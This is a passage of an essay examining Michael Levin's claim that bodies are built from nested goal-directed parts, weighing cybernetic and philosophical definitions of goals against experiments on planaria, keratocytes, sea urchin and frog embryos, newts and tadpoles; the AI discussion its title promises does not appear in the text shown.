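# Goal-directed parts within goal-directed wholes: the multiscale competency architecture and what it suggests about AI subagents

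## The claim that bodies are made of layers of goal-directed parts

When a salamander loses a leg, cells at the stump regrow the missing part and stop when the leg is complete. The amount of regrowth depends on where the leg was cut, but the result is the same.

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and his co-authors see cases like this one as examples of a general pattern in living bodies, in which the parts at every layer pursue their own goals. Molecular networks make up cells, cells make up tissues and organs, and organs make up organisms. In this view, a larger whole, such as an organ, gets its results by making some options easier for its parts and others harder, and leaves the individual steps to them. Levin (2022) named this organisation the multiscale competency architecture in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*. A competency here is a part's ability to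 reach its own goal when conditions change, without step-by-step instruction.

Three further papers develop the idea. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, recast it as movement through abstract spaces. Levin (2023), in *Darwin's agential materials*, applied it to evolution, and McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, stated it most compactly. Levin is an author of all four papers. All four are reviews or programmatic essays that rely on experiments published elsewhere, so they are better evidence of what the claim is than of whether it is true.

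### What "goal" means here

Levin and his colleagues use the word "goal" in an older technical sense from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. A goal in this sense is a state that a system tends to reach from different starting points and to restore after disturbance. It implies neither awareness nor desire, so the claim does not mean that body parts want things. A household thermostat has such a goal. It measures the temperature of the room and compares it with a chosen value, the set-point, say 20 degrees. If the room is at 17 degrees, the difference of three degrees is the error, and the thermostat switches on the heating until the error is gone. If an open window cools the room, the heating comes on again.

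The idea goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short paper by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, an introduction to that paper, it grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one. The 1943 paper describes a goal as a "final condition" and purposeful behaviour as behaviour controlled by the remaining error, which engineers call negative feedback. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful by this definition, but a clock is not, because although people build clocks for a purpose, the hands are not moving toward a final condition.

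Under this definition, goals do not require the future to act on the past, because the set-point and the error both exist in the present. That supposed requirement had been the standard complaint against talk of purposes in nature. A system can also have a goal and still miss it. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that a machine that overcorrects will swing past its target in ever wider oscillations. They compared it to a patient with cerebellar damage whose hand shakes more and more as a glass of water nears his mouth.

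In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977), the philosopher Ernest Nagel used two marks by which an outside observer could recognise a goal, plasticity and persistence. Bedau sets out Nagel's definitions in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is plastic with respect to some state if the system can reach that state by alternative paths or from different initial positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to internal or external events that threaten to keep it from that state. The regulation of water in a mammal's blood shows both marks. The water content stays near 90 percent because the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it, at rates that change when the animal drinks or sweats. Levin uses the same two marks to define goal-directedness.

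A marble in a bowl also has plasticity and persistence. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back after a push. Bedau uses the marble to argue that these two properties are not enough to make something goal-directed. Nagel also saw that if such cases counted, nearly every process in nature would be goal-directed, and the label would be useless for telling them apart. He therefore required that the balance between disturbance and correction come from how the system is put together, and not from laws of nature alone. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that holds a steam engine at a steady speed. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. Bedau answers that the marble also stops returning if someone smashes the bowl, so it still counts as goal-directed under Nagel's requirement.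 He concludes that the mistake is trying to define goals without any reference to value.

Levin instead accepts that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that faint versions of it run all through physics, and then asks which description of a given system gives the best prediction and control. Crediting a thermos flask with knowledge of whether to keep its contents hot or cold doesn't improve anyone's predictions, because thermodynamics is enough. But an observer can't predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go from Newton's laws alone. By this standard the marble is like the thermos, since one can change where it settles only by reshaping the bowl. The thermostat has a goal in a modest sense, because one can change where the system ends up by turning the dial, without altering the machinery or even understanding it.

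This makes goals depend partly on what is useful to an observer, and Bedau's objection to a similar view also applies here. Undiscovered organisms presumably have goals, even though nobody takes an interest in them. A defender of Levin can reply that the test is what an observer would find if they tried, whether or not anyone has. That reply seems adequate for experiments, but it leaves Bedau's philosophical question open.

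### Levels and problem spaces

In this literature, a level is a layer in the order of parts and wholes: molecular network, cell, tissue, organ, organism, and then swarm or society. Parts at different levels regulate very different things, and the concept of a problem space is meant to describe them all in the same terms. Fields and Levin define a space as a set of states with some notion of distance between them. The distance between two stretches of DNA, for example, might be the number of letters that differ. A problem space is the set of states a part has to move through to reach its goal. The thermostat's space has a single dimension, temperature. A cell has a transcriptional space, in which each point is a pattern of gene activity, and a physiological space of voltages and concentrations.

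Morphospace is the space of possible body shapes, and growth or repair is a path through it from one shape to another. The salamander's regrowing leg starts from a different shape depending on where it was cut, but it reaches the same final shape each time.

One event can be a move in several spaces at once. Fields and Levin give the example of an amoeba-like cell. When the cell switches on the gene for actin, a structural protein, it moves in transcriptional space. The protein lets it push out a limb-like extension, which is a move in the space of its own shapes, and the extension lets it crawl and catch prey in ordinary three-dimensional space. The prey then supplies energy for switching on genes. Investigators choose which of these spaces to work in, and Fields and Levin say that problem spaces depend on the observer. They also say that a statement about a system's goals is an engineering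 claim, which should be judged by the control it makes possible.

Spaces also let us describe how good a system is at reaching its goal. McMillen and Levin contrast a bar magnet, which moves toward another magnet until something blocks the direct path, with a system that looks for a way round. Levin illustrates the same difficulty with a dog that must first move further from its goal to get around a fence. The fence makes the goal harder to reach without moving it. A system's option space is the set of states or actions open to it, together with how hard each is to reach.

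### Three claims in one

The multiscale competency architecture combines three claims that are easy to run together.

1. Parts at each level have goals of their own. In Levin's definition, the subunits that make up each level are "themselves homeostatic agents", which is to say that they hold some quantity near a set-point and correct departures from it.
2. Higher levels steer lower ones by deforming their option spaces. The whole changes the costs, barriers or gradients that a part faces, so that the part's own behaviour serves the whole, much as a speed bump slows traffic without anyone taking the wheel. The alternative is micromanagement, in which the whole specifies each step that the part must take.
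3. Neither level needs information about the other's goal or details. McMillen and Levin write that the parts can do their work "without any inkling of the large-scale goals to which they contribute". In the other direction, the whole need not track the internal states of its parts.

The third claim has a precedent in the 1943 paper. Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that a person who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose rather than a movement. The arm reaches the glass without the person commanding particular muscles to contract to a certain degree in a certain order.

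Each claim could hold where another fails. A riverbed steers water, which has no goals, so steering does not require goal-directed parts. Cells might each regulate their own chemistry while the tissue's shape results from their interactions, without any steering from the higher level. On a football team, the players have their own aims and the coach sets incentives, so the first two claims hold, but the third fails because every player knows the team's score.

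The cells in a salamander's leg, acting together, reach the same anatomy from different starting points, which is good evidence for a goal at the level of the limb. But this does not show that any single cell has a goal, or explain how the state of the limb affects what a cell does.

The first and second claims are also in some tension. Fields and Levin say that once the higher level has shaped the landscape, the lower-level parts can "merely go down energy gradients". But the marble does that too, and if the parts of a body do nothing more, the first claim is close to empty. Levin partly concedes this, writing that every act of decision-making, including a human's, looks like mere mechanism on close enough inspection. His more useful answer is that competent parts can often do their local job even when the higher level has shaped the landscape imperfectly, because they correct errors themselves.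 A marble on a badly shaped slope ends up in the wrong place. So a part's competence shows in how it behaves when the conditions that normally guide it are somewhat off.

None of this depends on a view about minds in cells. Levin does hold such a view, and the 2022 paper places cells and tissues on a continuum of cognition with animals and people. But he says there that his hypotheses about biological mechanisms can be explored without accepting it. In 2023 he specified that he meant goal-directedness in a naturalistic, cybernetic and engineering sense. McMillen and Levin make no claim about first-person experience in groups of cells.

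### Nested parts, subroutines and subagents

McMillen and Levin say that the architecture of living things goes well beyond structural nesting, because each level solves problems in its own domain. The nesting itself is not in dispute. A clock also has nested parts, with teeth on gears, gears in a movement and a movement in a case, all working together. But no gear has a set-point, so if a tooth breaks, no gear shifts to make up for it, and the clock stops or runs wrong until someone repairs it. Levin draws the same distinction when he ranks systems by how one can influence them. He puts clocks at the bottom because the only way to change what a clock does is to alter its hardware. Simple homeostatic circuits rank higher because one can change their set-points instead.

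Three garden watering devices illustrate the kinds of parts a whole may contain. A hose is a passive component, which carries whatever water the tap sends through it. A sprinkler on a timer is a subroutine, a part that runs a fixed procedure when called and does not correct deviations from a goal. It waters for twenty minutes at six o'clock, in drought or rain. A valve with a moisture sensor in the soil is a subagent, a part of a larger agent that has its own goal and corrects deviations from it. It stays shut in the rain, opens for longer in a heatwave, and compensates for a small leak in the pipe.

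Levin uses the contrast between subroutines and subagents to explain why the architecture would matter for evolution. He imagines one organism whose subsystems each follow a genetically fixed series of steps, and another whose subsystems each work toward a target. A mutation might make an eye start to form in slightly the wrong place while also doing something useful elsewhere in the body. In the first organism, the eye stays where it is, and the damage may kill the animal before the useful effect can help it. In the second, the eye moves into position, so natural selection can act on the useful effect alone. Levin thinks real animals resemble the second kind, and he cites tadpoles whose displaced eyes and jaws moved to roughly normal places as the animals became frogs.

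Biologists often describe the parts of an embryo as modules that a simple signal can switch on, much as programmers describe subroutines. Levin accepts this description but holds that many of these modules are also subagents. A simple signal can start either kind of module, so one has to disturb a module while it runs to find out which kind it is. An oven and a kitchen timer, for example, can each be started with one action, but the oven then holds 180 degrees however often the cook opens the door, while the timer counts down regardless of what is in the oven.

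## When does a part have a goal of its own?

A heart valve has a function, meaning that it contributes to the whole, but it has no goal. Pressure from behind pushes its flap open and pressure from the front pushes it shut, so blood flows in only one direction. The circulation would fail without valves, but a valve does not hold blood flow at any particular value, and its flap has no way to close a leak. In a natural valve, living cells make some repairs, but this is the cells' own activity, and a carbon replacement valve works without it.

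So the usefulness of a part is no sign that it has a goal, since nearly every part of a healthy body is useful.

### Correction, isolation and conflict

Three tests help to tell whether a part has a goal as well as a function. To pass the correction test, a part must reduce an error of its own. This requires a variable, a set-point, a sensor that responds to departures from the set-point, and an effector that brings the variable back. A thermostat has all of these, but a heart valve has no set-point.

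To pass the isolation test, a part must keep making the same correction after it stops receiving signals from the whole. Suppose a central computer reads the temperature of every room in an office building and opens and closes the radiators. Each radiator seems to regulate its room, but the regulation stops if the computer fails. A radiator with its own thermostat would keep working. The test cuts off instructions but not supplies, since even a radiator with a thermostat needs hot water, and a cell in a dish needs food.

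A part passes the conflict test if its goal can conflict with the goal of the whole. When both goals call for the same behaviour, an observer can't tell which one the part is pursuing. If someone leaves a window open overnight, for example, the bedroom thermostat keeps the radiator hot even though the household is trying to cut its gas bill.

Only the correction test is part of the definition of a goal. The isolation and conflict tests help settle whose goal it is. A part that corrects errors only against a value the whole keeps sending it would fail the isolation test, but it would still be doing more than a valve does.

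### From molecules to organisms

The correction test looks for quite different things at different levels of a living system. These are standard examples:

| Level | Variable | Sensor | Effector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular network | Amount of tryptophan, an amino acid, in a bacterium | A protein that binds tryptophan | Genes for the enzymes that make tryptophan |
| Single cell | Volume of the cell | Proteins that respond to swelling, only partly known | Channels that let salts out, and water with them |
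| Tissue | Missing or misplaced anatomy | Unknown | Division, movement and specialisation of cells |
| Organism | Body temperature of a mammal | Temperature-sensitive nerve cells | Shivering, sweating, blood flow to the skin |

In the bacterium, tryptophan binds to the sensor protein, which attaches to the DNA and shuts off the genes for making more tryptophan. When tryptophan runs low, the protein detaches from the DNA and production resumes. The set-point depends on how tightly the protein binds tryptophan, so a mutation in the protein can shift it. The network passes the correction test, but there is little evidence on the other tests. It does nothing without the cell's machinery for making proteins, so it is hard to say what isolating it would mean. Some stretches of DNA copy themselves at the expense of the organism, but copying doesn't correct an error.

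Levin (2024), in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, cites another kind of evidence: gene regulatory networks (sets of genes that switch one another on and off) can show Pavlovian conditioning when given the patterns of stimuli used to train animals. That work used computer models. A network could also learn an association without holding anything near a set-point.

The case for single cells is much stronger. Many animal cells swell in dilute fluid, then release salts and shrink back toward their original volume, even in a dish outside the body. The usual example of conflict is a cancer cell that multiplies at the body's expense, although unlimited growth is not obviously error correction either.

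Tissues make striking corrections, which the next section takes up, but biologists have not settled what in a tissue detects that the anatomy is wrong. The isolation test also gives an odd result here. According to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, which surveys a century of cutting experiments on planarian flatworms, most amputations end with the regeneration of a complete worm. A severed tail grows a head, but the same tail would not if it were still attached, so cutting it off changes what it does rather than simply exposing a goal it was already pursuing. And since a piece of worm contains several tissues and its own stem cells, it is closer to a small organism than to a single tissue.

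Organisms correct errors, but the isolation test applies to them only if we treat them as parts of something larger, such as a group. An experiment on flatworms in barium included a comparison of worms alone and in groups.

### Flatworms that regrow their heads in barium

In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) kept planarians in barium chloride solution. Barium blocks potassium channels, the pores through which potassium ions cross a cell's membrane. Nerve cells depend on these channels for their electrical balance, and the worms' heads quickly degenerated. The worms stayed in the barium and grew new heads that it did not harm.

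The researchers then measured transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make of their active genes. The pattern suggested an adaptation to excitotoxicity, the damage nerve cells suffer when overexcited. Further experiments supported this. Blocking chloride and calcium channels allowed the original heads to survive barium, while blocking another family of channels, TRPM, caused adapted worms to lose their tolerance.

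Fields and Levin treat this as a search through transcriptional space. They say that adapted heads differ from normal ones in only "a handful of transcripts", that planarians do not encounter barium in the wild, and that planarian cells turn over too slowly for random variation and selection to find an answer. Blind trial and error does look hopeless, since there are about ten trillion ways to pick just three genes out of 40,000.

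A newer preprint found more than a handful of changed genes. In *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) point out that the 2019 study pooled RNA from several worms and did not control for changes caused by head regrowth itself. They sequenced worms individually: twelve that had regrown heads in barium, six untreated worms that had stayed intact, and six untreated worms that had regrown from tail pieces. Of 39,721 genes, 69 were more active in the barium worms than in the intact ones and 63 were less active, for a total of 132, or about a third of one percent. The tail-grown worms shared 42 of these changes, so the other 90 may be specific to barium.

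Several of the more active genes help move ions across membranes, as expected. Others are immune genes, and Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that bacteria may have multiplied as the old heads decayed. So some of the 90 changes may be unrelated to solving the barium problem. The comparison with tail-grown worms is also imperfect, because a tail piece has to rebuild most of a body, while the barium worms rebuilt only a head.

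The twelve barium worms fell into two clusters by gene activity, one of ten worms and one of two. Kapsetaki and colleagues read this as a hint of two distinct solutions but caution that two worms are too few to establish a second one. In a separate comparison, worms that had adapted alone differed consistently in only two transcripts from worms that had adapted in groups of thirty. A worm can therefore adapt without other worms around it, so it passes the isolation test when considered as a part of a group.

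It is harder to tell whether the adaptation passes the correction test. In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) describe it as a feedback process in which the system senses its disrupted state, compares it with normal function, and changes its gene activity until normal function returns. But the sequencing covers only the end of this process. Researchers sequenced only worms with fully regrown heads, and some worms had died in barium. Sequencing also destroys the worm, so researchers can't follow one animal's gene activity as it adapts.

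A simpler explanation for the same data is that overexcitation might switch on a fixed emergency response that evolved for other causes and happens to work against barium. Fields and Levin suggest something close to this, that the cells respond to barium as one case of a familiar class of problems. The response is a subroutine if it is fixed, but a subagent's correction if the cells keep adjusting until their electrical state is back to normal. To find out, one could change the dose of barium while the head regrows and see whether gene activity changes to match. Even if it does, each cell might be correcting only its own electrical state, with no goal at the level of the tissue.

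### Fish skin cells and their fragments

Fish keratocytes are skin cells that crawl quickly. They sometimes shed fragments that have about a quarter of the cell's surface area and no nucleus, yet crawl at similar speeds. In *Keratocyte Fragments and Cells Utilize Competing Pathways to Move in Opposite Directions*, Sun, Do and colleagues (2013) put both in an electric field. Without the field, cells and fragments wandered at random. In the field, whole cells crawled toward the cathode, the negative electrode, and fragments toward the anode, the positive one. Both turned around every time the researchers reversed the field.

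McMillen and Levin describe the intact cell as a collective of such fragments, which moves in the opposite direction from its parts. They offer this as a small example of how a whole can have different tendencies from its components.

Sun and colleagues explain the result as a competition between the two ends of the cell. A crawling cell extends its front with a growing network of the protein actin and contracts its rear with actin and the motor protein myosin. In their model, the field draws both the front and the rear toward the cathode, but only one end can face it. In a whole cell, the signal to the front is stronger, so the cell crawls toward the cathode. In a fragment, the signal to the rear is stronger, so the rear faces the cathode and the fragment crawls away.

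The researchers tested the model with drugs. When they blocked PI3K, an enzyme that relays signals to the front, most whole cells turned around and crawled to the anode, while fragments kept moving toward it as before. When they blocked myosin, fragments lost their preference for the anode and whole cells were unaffected. With both blocked, neither cells nor fragments followed the field. Sun and colleagues do not know why the balance differs between cells and fragments. Size does not seem to be the reason, since larger and smaller fragments kept their direction equally well. Calcium may explain the difference, because fragments lost their direction when it was removed from the surrounding fluid, but cells did not.

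For the correction test, the variable is the direction of crawling relative to the field. The sensor is probably a set of charged membrane molecules that drift when the field is on, as Allen, Mogilner and Theriot argue in *Electrophoresis of cellular membrane components creates the directional cue guiding keratocyte galvanotaxis* (2013). The effectors are actin and myosin.

A compass needle also swings back to its old heading after a push, but the magnetic field turns it directly. Sun and colleagues found good evidence that an electric field does not steer keratocytes by direct force. Sometimes a thin thread of membrane joined a fragment to its parent cell, and the two crawled in opposite directions for minutes, stretching the thread until it stopped them. Stretching it that far took more force than the field could exert on them. So the direction depends on internal signals, which a drug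 can change while the crawling continues. This is enough to say that a cell or fragment has the modest goal of keeping a heading, though nothing suggests that it is trying to reach a particular place.

The fragment is a less convincing example of a part with its own goal inside the cell. It was not a separate unit before it broke off, and cells are not assembled from such fragments. The reversal of whole cells under the PI3K drug is better evidence, because it reveals a tendency toward the anode that was already present in the intact cell but was outweighed. But this is a conflict between two signalling pathways, and there is no evidence that either pathway corrects errors by itself.

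Two kinds of cell can move in opposite directions in an electric field without one being part of the other. *Electrically stimulated cell migration and its contribution to wound healing* reports that epithelial cells, which cover surfaces such as the cornea, move to the cathode, while fibroblasts from the tissue beneath move to the anode. A whole can also move in the same direction as its parts. Sun, Reid and colleagues (2023), in *Electric field–guided collective motility initiation of large epidermal cell groups*, found that large groups of zebrafish keratocytes set off toward the cathode, as single cells do.

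### Is it enough that talk of goals is useful?

Mechanism matters less to Levin than it does in these tests, because he judges talk of goals by the prediction and control it allows. He wrote in 2024 that claims about cognition concern researchers' formal models and "not the system itself". On this view, a surgeon is right to treat a patient as a machine, although a psychotherapist would be wrong to. McMillen and Levin add that it matters most whether such talk suggests new discoveries, since one can patch almost any theory to fit old results. The strongest objection to treating usefulness as enough is that a description can be useful where nothing corrects an error. Light passing from air into water takes the quickest path, so a lens designer can predict and control it exactly by treating it as if its goal were to save time. Levin could answer that the ordinary law of refraction works just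 as well without goals. But then whether something has a goal would depend on which other theories are available, and a cell would lose its goal once someone worked out its mechanism. Sun and colleagues predicted the reversal of whole keratocytes from competing signals, without mentioning goals, and it would be strange if that had changed what the cells are. Usefulness is a good reason to try describing something as having a goal, but one still has to look for the sensor, the set-point and the correction.

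### Can a cell lose its agency inside a body?

In *Multicellular agency*, Arnellos and Moreno (2015) base their account of agency on how living things are organised. For them, an agent changes its surroundings in ways that help keep it in existence. Sweating serves the body but does not count as an action in this sense, because it does not change the environment to the organism's benefit.

Arnellos and Moreno separate constitutive processes, which build and maintain a system, from interactive processes, through which it acts on its surroundings in response to what it detects. In an agent, each kind depends on the other. When a bacterium swims toward sugar, the sugar maintains its body, and its body drives and controls the swimming. They call this mutual dependence constitutive-interactive closure.

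They then ask when an action belongs to a group of cells as a whole. They compare swarming bacteria, a colonial green alga, the Venus flytrap and the jellyfish, and argue that, as well as coordination among its cells, the whole must have a regulatory centre, such as the jellyfish's nervous system, that ties its behaviour to its growth and maintenance.

Arnellos and Moreno describe the cells of multicellular systems as agents themselves, but under their definition, some cells in a well-integrated body seem to lose agency they would have alone. A muscle cell in a jellyfish contracts when nerve cells signal to it. The contraction moves the animal, the animal catches food, and the muscle cell receives a share. Contracting therefore helps the cell stay alive only through what the whole jellyfish does. A free-living amoeba, by contrast, crawls to its own food and lives on it. White blood cells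 are in between, since they chase bacteria through the body but live on what the blood supplies.

In *Organizational requirements for multicellular autonomy*, Arnellos, Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo (2014) call an integrated body a "second-order autonomous system", which suggests that its cells keep some of their autonomy.

Levin could reply that a cell doesn't need this kind of agency to have a goal. A muscle cell that returns to its normal volume after swelling has corrected an error, whether or not it acts on the outside world. He could also argue that a cell's surroundings include other parts of the same body. Fields and Levin use the word "environment" in this broader sense, and they describe cells inside an embryo as trading information for food from the outer cells. By that definition, a muscle cell that does its work and gets fed in return would be an agent.

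The argument about surroundings is too broad, because almost any living cell in contact with others would qualify, and Arnellos and Moreno's question of who is acting would go unanswered. The appeal to simpler goals is more persuasive, but it needs evidence from cells that are still in the body. McMillen and Levin themselves say that cells that lose contact with their tissue's signals can revert to behaving like single-celled organisms, so a goal that a cell shows in a dish may be one it acquired when it left the body. A better experiment would be to disturb a single cell inside intact tissue and check whether that cell, rather than its neighbours, makes the correction.

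## Reaching the same anatomy by different means

Since the 1880s, embryologists have cut embryos apart, squashed them, poisoned them and changed the size of their cells, and many of the animals still developed normal or nearly normal anatomy. Biologists call development regulative when it produces normal anatomy even though cells have been removed, added, moved or altered.

The case for goals at the level of tissues rests mainly on such experiments. The argument has three steps:

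1. The end state stays the same when conditions change.
2. The means of reaching it vary, and include means that normal development does not use.
3. So the tissue regulates toward an anatomical end.

McMillen and Levin draw on the psychologist William James, who defined intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means.

### Half an embryo can make a whole larva

In 1888, the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux destroyed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle. *Experimental Embryology* (1909) describes how the other cell kept dividing and formed exactly half an embryo, either left or right, ending abruptly at the dead tissue. Roux concluded that the fates of cells are already fixed at the two-cell stage.

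Three years later, Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos until the cells separated. Each cell grew into a complete but smaller larva. According to an article from Arizona State University, Driesch considered two explanations for why his result differed from Roux's. Either frogs and sea urchins differ, or the dead cell, which Roux had left in place, held back the living one. In 1910, Jesse McClendon got Driesch's result with frogs, which favours the second explanation. Roux's surviving cell apparently did not detect that half an animal was missing and developed as though it still had a living neighbour. This suggests that cells respond to contact or signals from nearby cells, not to the state of the whole embryo.

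A separated sea urchin cell first divides as if its partner were still attached, producing an open half-ball, which then closes into a sphere. An undisturbed embryo never has to close up in this way. Driesch's drawings from 1892, which UNSW Embryology reproduces, include halves of sixteen-cell embryos that went on to become complete individuals. Embryos that came only partly apart became conjoined twins.

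Roux also theorized that each division gives different nuclei different instructions. Driesch tested this in 1893 by gently pressing embryos between two glass plates, as Oxford University Press' *Further Development 2.2* explains. The pressure changed the direction of the third division, so nuclei ended up in parts of the embryo they would not normally reach. The embryos still made normal larvae.

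Not every animal can do this. *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins* (2025), which revisits Driesch's experiment, lists comb jellies, solitary sea squirts and tusk shells as exceptions. In these animals, maternal substances in the egg determine cell fates early. Even in the mouse, the first two cells can differ in their ability to form a whole embryo. *Differences in blastomere totipotency in 2-cell mouse embryos are a maternal trait* attributes this to an uneven distribution of the mother's RNA.

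Sea urchin development depends on the egg's contents too. The first two divisions run from the top of the egg to the bottom, like cuts between the segments of an orange, so each of the four cells gets a share of both ends. The third division runs around the equator. When Sven Hörstadius later separated upper halves from lower ones, the upper halves typically became hollow balls of cells with no gut. A maternal signal, Panda, also varies from one side of the egg to the other and sets the direction from back to belly. *The Maternal Maverick/GDF15-like TGF-β Ligand Panda Directs Dorsal-Ventral Axis Formation* notes that this seems hard to square with Driesch's result. One possible explanation is that each quarter of the egg still has a side with more of the signal and a side with less, and that this difference may be enough to set the direction.

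### Twins from older embryos

Embryos with thousands of cells can also regulate. *Experimental duplication of bilaterian body axes in spider embryos* describes how frog embryos cut into left and right halves at about 4,000 cells can give two complete tadpoles, and how each fragment of an early chick embryo can form a body axis. Earlier workers had seldom managed to produce frog twins, but Moriyama and De Robertis reported them from half or more of the embryos they cut.

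How well half a frog embryo recovers depends on the direction of the cut. A small group of cells on the embryo's future back, called the organizer, sends signals that pattern the rest. A cut between left and right gives each half some of the organizer, but a cut between back and belly leaves all of it in the back half. The back half can still make a small, well-proportioned tadpole, while the belly half becomes a lump of skin, blood and gut-like tissue without a head or a spine. The belly half does not correct this very large error because it lacks the organizer.

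Scratching an early bird embryo can produce conjoined twins or triplets. The embryo is a flat disc of cells at this stage, and the scratches divide it into islands. Each island starts forming its own embryo before the scratches heal. McMillen and Levin illustrate this with a pair of conjoined ducks. They add that conjoined twins often have organs on the wrong side of the body, perhaps because cells in the middle could belong to either the left side of one twin or the right side of the other.

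McMillen and Levin conclude that genes do not fix the number of embryos in a disc. Twinning also makes it harder to say what the tissue's goal is. If the disc's goal were to make one duck, it should have gone back to doing so once the scratches healed, but it made two. Any goal must therefore belong to whichever cells are communicating at the time, and it must be something like "a complete body from the cells present here". Similarly, an unusually large eye-forming region in a frog can split into several eyes of normal size.

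### Newts with oversized cells

In the 1940s, the Princeton embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts with abnormal numbers of chromosomes. A newt egg exposed to heat or cold shock soon after fertilisation sometimes keeps an extra set, and cells with more chromosomes grow larger. *Maintenance of normal structure in heteroploid salamander larvae* (Fankhauser, 1945) compared animals with one to five sets of chromosomes, where the normal number is two. The animals were roughly normal in size because those with larger cells had fewer of them.

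The kidney tubules, which are narrow pipes, also kept their size. In cross-section, a normal tubule is a ring of several cells around a channel. The newts with larger cells had fewer cells in each ring. In those with five sets of chromosomes, a single cell sometimes bent around the channel to form the whole wall.

Levin often cites this case. In *Bioelectric networks*, he points out that the two kinds of tubule need different molecular mechanisms. A ring of several cells depends on how the cells attach to and pull on each other, while a single cell has to bend its internal skeleton. He interprets this as top-down control, in which the tissue uses whichever mechanism produces the right anatomy.

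The newt's constant size may need no control, because an egg with extra chromosomes is no bigger than any other egg, and dividing the same material into larger cells gives fewer of them. This would not explain how a single cell closes into a tube. However, single-celled tubes are common in animals, including in the finest blood vessels, so the mechanism already exists in other animal cells even though it is new to the newt's kidney. Fankhauser examined preserved slices, which show the tubules' final form. To show that tubules regulate their width, he would have had to stretch or narrow one while it was forming and find that it returned to normal.

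### Tadpoles that rearrange their faces

In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) tracked the correction over time. They produced deformed tadpoles of the clawed frog *Xenopus* by interfering with a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes. Levin calls these "Picasso" tadpoles because parts of their faces are out of place. The researchers marked the same points on each face at successive ages and compared their positions statistically. Over the first few months, the jaws and the branchial arches, which support the gills, became closer to normal in shape and position.

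The displaced structures reached the right places by moving abnormally. Suppose a jaw normally moves half a millimetre forward as the head grows. A displaced jaw that moved the same way would stay just as displaced. To end up in the right place, it has to move a different distance or in a different direction. Vandenberg and colleagues found that displaced structures did move significantly differently from normal ones, and suggested that each structure measures its position relative to the organs around it and adjusts.

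McMillen and Levin describe these tadpoles as becoming normal frogs, but the measurements are of tadpoles that had not yet gone through metamorphosis, which extensively rebuilds the body.

Another laboratory at Tufts tested whether tadpoles correct other kinds of damage. Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, damaged embryos in four ways: with ethanol, with the drug thioridazine, with another drug called ICI 118,551, and with a synthetic strand that blocks a gene needed for cartilage. They then compared tadpoles at stage 45, when feeding starts, with tadpoles at stage 49, when buds for the hind legs appear. For each group they scored the cartilage of the face:

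| Treatment | What they counted | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Severe defects | More than 60% | 13% |
| Gene-blocking strand | Any visible defect | About 80% | 43% |
| Ethanol | Severe defects | 24% | 12% |
| ICI 118,551 | Severe defects or missing cartilage | At least 90% | At least 90% |

Other measurements of the thioridazine group agree with the table. The angle between the nostrils and the midline was more than 10 degrees from normal at stage 45 and less than 3 degrees at stage 49. The angle at the corners of the mouth became statistically indistinguishable from normal, and the error in eye shape fell by about two thirds. But the corrections were often incomplete. Tadpoles that received the gene-blocking strand on the left side kept a smaller left eye, and the left corner of the mouth moved further from normal while the right improved.

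The drug ICI 118,551 left many tadpoles without some of their facial cartilage, and the missing cartilage did not grow later. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles at this age can reshape existing cartilage but cannot make a missing piece.

In some tadpoles treated with thioridazine that had two misshapen eyes, one eye improved greatly and the other did not. This suggests that each eye corrects itself separately, without a plan for the whole face. When the researchers gave tadpoles pergolide, a drug that imitates the signalling chemical dopamine, the nostrils of the thioridazine group no longer moved to their proper angle, although the eyes still improved. Pergolide also shifted the nostrils of healthy tadpoles. The same process may both maintain a normal face and repair an abnormal one, or the drug may simply push nostrils out of place in any tadpole.

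The treatments may simply have delayed the growth of the face, which later caught up on its usual course. In that case, no part of the tadpole would have to detect an error. Untreated tadpoles also grew more alike over the same period, so ordinary growth does remove some irregularities. This explanation fits much of the 2019 data but not the abnormal movements reported in 2012, so the 2012 finding is more important.

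Pinet and colleagues had assumed that tadpoles could correct most defects as long as no structure was missing. The same laboratory has since found an exception. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) compared thioridazine with the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. At stage 45, the ceratohyal, a large cartilage of the lower face, was about equally out of line in both groups. By stage 49, its angle was normal in the thioridazine tadpoles but had moved further from normal in the ivermectin tadpoles. The front cartilage of the lower jaw got worse in every ivermectin tadpole. Eyes that had looked normal at stage 45 were misshapen by stage 49, although the researchers had removed the drug long before.

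Jones and colleagues counted a feature as corrected once it no longer differed significantly from normal. This standard is lenient because small differences can easily go undetected. By that standard, some thioridazine defects, including abnormal lower jaw width, improved but were not corrected. The facial nerves also developed differently in the two groups, so nerves may take part in the correction. Jones and colleagues say it remains unclear how the animals detect a defect.

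### Does a constant end show a goal?

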